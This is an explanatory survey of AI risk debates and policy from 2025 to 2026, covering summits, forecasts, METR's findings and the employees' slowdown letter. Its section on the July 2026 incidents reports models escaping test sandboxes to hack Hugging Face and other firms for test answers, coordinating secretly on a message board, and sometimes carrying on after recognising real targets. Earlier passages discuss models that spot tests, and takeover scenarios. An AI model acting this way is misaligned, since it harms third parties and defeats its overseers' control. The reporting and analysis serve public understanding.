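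Raji and Vance both feared that rules meant to prevent catastrophe would protect the big companies. Raji wanted lawmakers to regulate present harms instead, while Vance wanted less regulation overall and criticised European privacy and content rules in the same speech.

### From safety to security

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would have a new team for criminal misuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

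Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. This is plausible, since the institute had always studied the most serious risks. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned". He said the government had promised to address bias through the renamed institute, and that it was unclear who would do so now.

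The renaming fits poorly with the idea that less talk of catastrophe leaves more room for present harms. In Paris, jobs and energy did get more attention as talk of catastrophe declined. But in London, the government dropped bias when it changed its language about safety, and kept its interest in weapons and cyberattacks. Other present harms, such as fraud and abuse images, fared better than bias.

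### Why the issue rose and fell

The governments' attention followed politics more closely than evidence, and it faded without anyone having shown that AI was safe. Sunak had lost office by the time of the Paris summit, and its host, Emmanuel Macron, had other aims. *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that French organisers hoped to attract investment to European AI.

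The American election mattered more. President Biden's order on AI had required safety testing, and in 2024 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued for SB 1047 on the ground that a future administration could rescind that order. Donald Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, three weeks before Vance's speech. The risk of such a reversal helps to explain why both sides fought so hard over a state bill.

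Competition with China is harder to assess. China signed both the Bletchley and Paris texts, so it was willing to cooperate at least to that extent. In California, opponents of regulation nevertheless used the fear of falling behind China, and Vance spoke in Paris of adversaries who stole AI to strengthen their armies. The fear may be justified, because the statements China signed imposed no obligations. But the same rivalry makes it harder for any country to slow down alone, which was one reason for holding international summits.

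The release of ChatGPT and the two open letters of 2023 helped put catastrophic risk on government agendas at first. No comparably dramatic event between the Bletchley and Paris summits showed voters that a model might escape control. Autonomous AI agents and evidence about their behaviour were still fairly new.

### The international report and the India summit

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley continued after the summits changed their name. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, in February 2026, to present at the AI Impact Summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The advisers included both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against making extinction a global priority. The report makes no policy recommendations.

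In his foreword to the report, the British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote of inclusive growth and a sustainable future. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in his that, for India and other developing countries, safety is closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. People without access to a useful technology may reasonably see that as a more pressing problem than the risk of losing control of it.

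The report, the official text most concerned with advanced AI, narrowed its scope as the summits around it broadened. The first edition, from January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second left these to other bodies, including a new United Nations panel, and concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. It still covered jobs, fraud and manipulation, so it was not a report on extinction.

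Loss of control has its own chapter, among the risks from malfunctions and alongside ordinary unreliability. The first edition had described the experts' disagreement without averaging their views. They broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not escape human control. Some thought such an escape was implausible in the following years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This is more useful to a policymaker than a median of 5 percent, because it shows that people can have a reason to act on the risk without thinking it likely.

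The second edition calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The edition also reports that waiting has become riskier in one respect. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. A government that asks for evidence first, as Newsom did, therefore needs tests that a model cannot recognise.

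## The 2025 call to ban superintelligence and the case that AI is a normal technology

In 2025, governments shifted their attention from catastrophic risks to investment and security, while writers outside government disagreed more sharply about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. A group of forecasters described how it might arrive in 2027, and tens of thousands of people called for a ban on building it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued instead that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity had.

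Much of the dispute is about how soon the change will come and how abrupt it will be. If it takes decades, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes, but they may not if AI goes from useful assistant to superintelligence within a year.

### The book and its reviewers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. Engineers create a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to say what goals the system has. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce goals that only loosely resemble the intended ones. They compare it with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants,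 but people still invented contraception.

The mismatch does little harm in a weak system, but a superintelligence could take the energy and materials that people need to live. Engineers usually learn from failures. The book argues that here they would have to learn from systems too weak to take over, then succeed at the first attempt with one that could. It therefore calls for an international halt, enforced through control of advanced chips. It gives no date for a takeover, on the grounds that the timing is much harder to predict than the outcome.

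Some reviewers thought the argument depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities that the book did not defend. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, objected that if systems improve gradually, developers can learn from ones that are nearly dangerous. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, also found the comparison with evolution weak, since developers can test a model, retrain it and watch what it does.

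Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there will be a first system able to take over however slowly AI improves, and that tests on weaker systems cannot show how it will behave once it has that option. This is correct, but speed still matters because lessons from one model are more likely to apply to the next if the next is only slightly more capable. Gradual progress would not refute their book, but it should make anyone less certain of its conclusion, which Yudkowsky and Soares hold with near certainty.

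Others reject the whole scenario. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls it a persistent trope of science fiction. That doesn't rule it out, since the moon landing was also a science fiction trope before it happened. The article does accept that advanced AI deserves thoughtful regulation.

### A story about 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the blogger Scott Alexander and several colleagues were much more willing to name a year. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The plot depends on recursive self-improvement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this as a cycle in which AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems, which then help more. If the cycle runs fast enough, it leads to an "intelligence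 explosion".

By mid-2027 in the story, AI agents do most of OpenBrain's research and make it ten times as fast. They create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and by the end of the year there is a superintelligence whose goals do not match its makers'. The United States and China race each other throughout, which makes it harder for anyone to stop. In one ending, the AI wipes out humanity around 2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

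JD Vance referred to the scenario in a May 2025 interview, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), while the neuroscientist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction. The scenario is fictional and was presented as one possibility among several. The more useful question is whether AI research can speed itself up in this way, and there was little evidence on that until late 2026.

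### What the signatories agreed on

The organisers of the 2023 pause letter tried again on 22 October 2025, this time with one sentence. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met:

1. "Broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. "Strong public buy-in".

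The call had 71,390 signatures in an early count, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry and his wife Meghan alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The signatories also included five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

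The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes signatories who agree that nobody should build superintelligence now but differ on what should come next. Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to build it and says people could by definition neither understand nor control it. If so, nobody could meet the first condition. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another actor, talks mostly about chatbots that groom children and sell advertising. Stuart Russell says the statement is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

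The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether there is "broad scientific consensus." Bengio and Yann LeCun have disagreed about the danger for years, so a strict reading could make the prohibition permanent. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement's own page defines it as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most," a threshold a machine might reach years earlier. Anyone writing a law would have to choose a definition, as members of Congress found when they drafted a ban in 2026.

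The institute published a poll of Americans on the same day. 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark concluded from the last figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95 percent include anyone who was undecided or wanted only light rules. The relevant figure is the 64 percent, which is still a clear majority.

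### Four speeds of change

Narayanan had argued in 2023 that extinction was not an urgent priority. In April 2025 he and Kapoor offered a fuller alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds:

- **Invention** is the development of new methods, such as large language models. It can be very fast.
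- **Innovation** turns methods into products, and it slows down wherever mistakes are costly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades, because developers could not let early versions crash as often as AlphaZero lost.
- **Adoption** is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.
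- **Diffusion** is the wider process in which organisations, habits and laws adjust. Electricity did not show up clearly in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

A hospital example shows why the later stages are slow. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting diagnoses that doctors had made. Such errors are hard to find in advance, and hospitals that have experienced one will be careful about adopting the next product.

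"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's effects will come slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the essay, but Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers in their newsletter of the same name that they had misunderstood it.

In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk objects to the word "normal" because anything on the scale of electricity sounds rather abnormal. Narayanan does not dispute the scale, but he thinks the change will take decades because many things have to go right between a new capability and its effects, and because people can influence each of them.

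### Control without superhuman overseers

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control advanced AI without being smarter than it. Similarly, a bank can limit what a brilliant trader may do without hiring a smarter one to watch. They argue that control is possible even if the system's goals are imperfect, and wrote in September 2025 that it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI systems.

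But a trader who wanted to cheat would look for gaps in the limits, and a superhuman one might find them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes that control is enough without alignment. The escapes from test environments in 2026 also suggest that control is harder than the two authors thought, though better containment might have prevented the escapes.

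Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is an incoherent idea. They see few real tasks in which machines could beat people by as much as they do in chess, and they make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution on the savannah to have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability has never depended on biology alone, because people also use tools, including AI. Their answer makes the forecasting prediction harder to refute, since every improvement in AI may also improve the human team.

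### Resilience or prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if the danger comes gradually and from many directions, governments should prepare society to withstand it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they compare this policy of resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands.

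Nonproliferation has worked to some extent for nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI has no such bottleneck, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore delay the spread of AI only briefly, and governments would have to keep tightening them until they controlled what researchers could publish. In the 1990s the American government restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

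Resilience would mean paying experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, or screening orders for synthetic biological material. For years, security researchers have used automated tools that find far more software flaws than a person could. These tools mostly helped defenders, because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems.

This is a good case against relying on restrictions alone. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition may be rough, that restricting access might help in the short run, and that the American government has been bad at building resilience so far. They also concede that their argument about slow adoption does not apply to misuse, because criminals can use AI without the organisational changes that slow companies down. But they dismiss the chip bottleneck too quickly. Training the largest models takes huge numbers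 of advanced chips, which are hard to make and fairly easy to count, so Yudkowsky and Soares want to control them.

A policy of resilience would offer little protection against a machine that could outplan all the defenders. A worldwide halt would give up cures and prosperity and concentrate power in governments, with no benefit if no such machine was coming.

### Is AGI worth aiming for?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to AGI as a goal. In May 2025 they argued that it is "not a milestone", because no level of capability would bring sudden effects by itself. If AGI means doing all economically valuable work, the set of tasks it must do keeps changing, since the tasks that machines take over become cheap and people turn to others. They doubt that anyone could tell, even afterwards, whether a company had built AGI. Forecasters avoid this problem by choosing something measurable. On the forecasting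 site Metaculus, a question about machines matching human intelligence depends on exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95 percent chance by 2040, but exam answers are weak evidence of who will still have a job.

Events so far fit this view. OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI was here, and no visible break in the economy followed. But a concept can mark a real difference without having a sharp boundary, and it can be right to prepare for a change that has no exact date, as parents do for a child's adulthood.

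Some supporters of a ban also think AGI is a poor goal, because they consider it too dangerous. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute contrasts the powerful tools that people want for science and medicine with machines designed to replace them. He and the Princeton authors would probably agree about many products.

### Evidence from mathematics, software and AI research

The clearest evidence for rapid change comes from mathematics. AI now answers questions that had been open for decades, much sooner than most researchers surveyed in 2023 expected. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because mathematics has few of the obstacles they describe. A computer can check a proof without a clinical trial, and a wrong proof hurts nobody. But the results are strong evidence against the view that AI can only recombine what people already know.

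Software has moved quickly too. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared to be modest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly, and that people in his own field were the first to face the question of how to adapt. A month earlier, he and Kapoor had argued that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not. Capabilities can advance rapidly without replacing engineers if engineers spend less time writing code and more time deciding what to build and checking the result.

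AI research matters most, because *AI 2027* depends on it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and reported its findings in November 2026. It used an internal index that combines many test scores into one, a method described in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

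METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speedup. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). But METR would not have been surprised if the overall figure were as low as 1.3, which would reduce the AI-only figure to 1.24. METR also removed key evidence from the public version of its report, so outsiders cannot check why it ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. Most tests in the index have clear aims and checkable answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests exaggerate AI's practical usefulness.

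Even so, this is the first substantial evidence that the cycle in *AI 2027* has begun. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had published an essay (listed in *At a glance*) that used two case studies to argue that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The two findings are compatible, because agents can speed research up a great deal before they can do all of it, but METR's matters more for judging how near the change is.

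### A forecast that moved both ways

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has changed its forecasts several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than before, partly because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly and began to use reports of how much AI speeds up programmers.

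The table shows two milestones. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Probably early 2030s |
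| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

METR's report was the biggest reason for the last change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, AI is speeding up research about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They want companies to pause or slow down because they think nobody is on track to align such an AI.

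Several simple extrapolations gave them dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. That date deserves the least trust because the model had just missed badly. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version had given a speed-up this large less than a 4 percent chance, and they are not sure why it was wrong. The simpler extrapolations are harder to dismiss, although some rely on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, which may overstate the benefit.

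### Jobs and productivity

The economy looks much more like what the Princeton authors described. In May 2026 they cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who had found average economic growth in the United States, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring.

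The data are more mixed for particular groups. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mentions substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. A national average can hide such losses, or a hard year for people seeking a first job. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor found in 2025 that AI helped most professionals modestly and seldom replaced them.

Kokotajlo's own record supports the idea that technology and society change at different speeds. In 2021 he wrote a forecast called "What 2026 looks like", and Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong.

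But normal unemployment levels in 2026 are weak evidence against *AI 2027*, in which the decisive events happen inside one company a year later. An AI laboratory also has few of the obstacles that slow down a hospital. Its staff build the tools they use, can test many of their ideas on computers, and need no regulator's permission to try a new method. It is therefore hard to tell from slow adoption elsewhere whether AI research can speed itself up, or from fast research how soon hospitals will change. It is unclear whether a superintelligence in a laboratory would have to wait for everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would, because it would still need data, experiments and other people's cooperation.

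Slow change could also be dangerous. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over the economy, culture and politics piece by piece until they can no longer take them back. He finds these incomplete because they leave out the people who would notice and resist. Narayanan and Kapoor also count on resistance, though it is easier to organise against a sudden threat than against something convenient.

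### What each side has given up

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have revised their forecast dates by years in one direction and then by years in the other. They said in advance that this might happen, and revising is better than defending a failed forecast. But a reader in January 2026 and a reader in November 2026 could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same group, so "likely in 2027" deserves less weight than a measurement.

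Narayanan has made a less noticeable change to the theory itself. In September 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026 he said that it was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* predicts such a discontinuity. Narayanan added that he was not very worried about the possibility, and that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

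The AI Futures Project's central forecast will be easier to check than Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It will have failed if no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If a company does have one by then, Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that the effects will take decades, and it may take years to find out whether they are right.

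## The security breach of July 2026 and the AI employees' letter

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident raised the question of whether companies could control the models they already had. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to slow AI research.

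### The breach and later disclosures

OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of its models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had weakened their safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what they could do. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

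Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that the intruder accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models. OpenAI later found that the models behind the intrusion had also entered four accounts on other services during the incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names Modal Labs as a second company the models had hacked.

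The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases.

| Company | Disclosed | Whose systems the models entered | How the models got online |
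|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face, plus accounts on other services | Broke out of an environment meant to be isolated |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations | A contractor's test environment was online by mistake |
| Meta | Early August | One company | The same mistake |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | The same mistake |

The contractor in the last three cases was Irregular, which runs security tests for AI companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying it had notified the relevant laboratories in late July. Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks later, when The Wall Street Journal reported them.

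### Loss of control or ordinary security failure?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that OpenAI's models had cheated to complete a task they were given, rather than run amok. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that talk of an AI acting on its own takes some of the pressure off the company, because people had decided to switch off the safeguards. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in running the models in a badly isolated environment without watching them closely enough to shut them down.

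Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair description if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malice. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the incident involved the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for hacking.

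These experts disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. None of them thought the models had turned malicious. The argument for existential risk rests on the difficulty of giving a system exactly the goal its designers have in mind, and doesn't require malice. A model that steals the answers to a test has much the same fault as the program that drove its boat in circles for points, except that the boat program could not act outside its game. Woodward meant his description to play down the incident, but it is close to what people worried about alignment had been predicting.

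The breach gives less support to the later steps of that argument. Nothing OpenAI had disclosed by the end of July suggests that the models tried to preserve themselves or resist correction, and a company's security team stopped them. A stronger reason for worry is how little OpenAI saw. Its researchers said in August that the models had been using an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, asked what chance other organisations had if the companies that build the models could not contain them.

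Cools and Hutchins are right that OpenAI was responsible, but its carelessness doesn't rule out misalignment. A model that followed its makers' intentions would have stayed out of Hugging Face even if it could get in, and a secure environment would have contained a model that didn't follow them.

Anthropic's incidents fit the ordinary explanation better. The company had told its models that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to take real companies for part of the exercise. It therefore judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Even so, its three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

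- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 noted in its written reasoning that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

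A false belief about the internet cannot fully explain what Opus 4.7 did. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder description, though it has asked METR to review the evidence. Google's model stopped too when it recognised real companies, so newer models may be getting better at stopping in such cases. But a prototype that was among OpenAI's most capable models took part in the most serious breach. As Anthropic says, these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. A better test would run several models in the same sealed copy of the internet and vary only whether their instructions list the systems that are off limits.

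The ordinary explanation did not reassure some politicians. An August letter to Meta, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), calls such "misconfigurations" unacceptable when the stakes are this high and asks for federal testing standards. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". The politicians' position makes sense whichever explanation is right, because a model that hacks a power station does the same harm even if the cause is a wrong setting.

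### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that progress would then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that society might need to buy time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the American government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

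The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some coverage missed this, including CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, says he thinks that not asking for a slowdown yet and using the mild word "pace" let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act.

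akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 267 were anonymous, or nearly a quarter. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The list grew to 1,273 verified signatories by 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 1,324 on 2 August.

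The letter's senior signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and several of his co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and its head of AI safety also signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI. Mowshowitz found Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which owns xAI, conspicuously absent.

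Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that puts the share who signed at 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the count of signatories includes people from other parts of Google. Some signatories were not researchers, including a recruiter and an account executive. As with the extinction statement, nobody knows how many people saw the letter and declined to sign it.

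The signatories wanted quite different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Another colleague, who signed as Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy shared with many superintelligences.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter was not simply a protest by employees against their managers.

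### How it differed from the 2023 pause letter

Anyone could sign the March 2023 letter, and nobody from OpenAI had signed it when it was published. The 2026 letter had less than a twentieth as many signatories, but they all worked for companies that build AI. Like Hinton, they were hard to dismiss as outsiders, though their jobs gave critics more reason to ask about their motives.

The demand had changed too. In 2023 the drafters wanted an immediate pause but could not explain how anyone would verify it. Three years later, the employees asked for the means to verify and enforce a slowdown, without giving a date for one. This was much easier for companies to accept. OpenAI's endorsement says that the world will need to pace AI if its progress accelerates enough "at some point in the future". The pause letter had quoted almost the same phrase from OpenAI and stated that this point had already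 come.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes one critic of the new letter, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote that the companies "could just stop". To some extent they already had. After the breach, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, while Anthropic suspended its riskier training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. A company can therefore pause part of its work on its own when it has a fault to fix. But it risks far less by pausing for a few weeks than by slowing down indefinitely, which could let competitors take the lead.

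Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In the strict version, everyone does better if all hold back, but each player does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Mutual trust would not solve this, so the companies would need a rule with penalties. Some companies may instead be glad to slow down once they know their rivals have, and they would need only a reliable way to check on one another. The letter's request for both technical and governance tools covers either case but does not describe them.

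Some of the technical work has begun. Mowshowitz links to research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggesting that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly, given enough information. An inspector could then rerun a sample of them to check whether a company had reported its computing honestly. Such checks would not reveal a hidden data centre.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The letter proposes an international effort, and Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Washington may be the harder problem, since the Trump administration had argued that international governance of AI would hobble the United States. One of Mowshowitz's readers compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence on governments.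 Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because they give officials political cover to act.

Nate Soares, who had signed the pause letter, thought the new one still understated the danger. He wrote that experts disagreed about whether AI had a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed that way about its safety. He wanted the signatories to say "stop". Mowshowitz agreed with him about the risk but expected the letter to lose many signatures if it used that word, which seems likely given what Ball and McCoy wrote.

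### The summer's other proposals

The employees' letter competed with several other statements. Technology companies had published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure. It defends open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia and Palantir, and Willison counted 235 by early August. He reads the letter as an attempt to stop the government from restricting open models in the name of safety. The fear of restrictions had some basis. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had recently suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

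The companies argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Hugging Face's experience supports their argument. According to the Australian Computer Society, it tried to analyse the attack with American commercial models, but their safeguards got in the way, so it used an open Chinese model instead. However, nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic did not sign. It warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban on open models.

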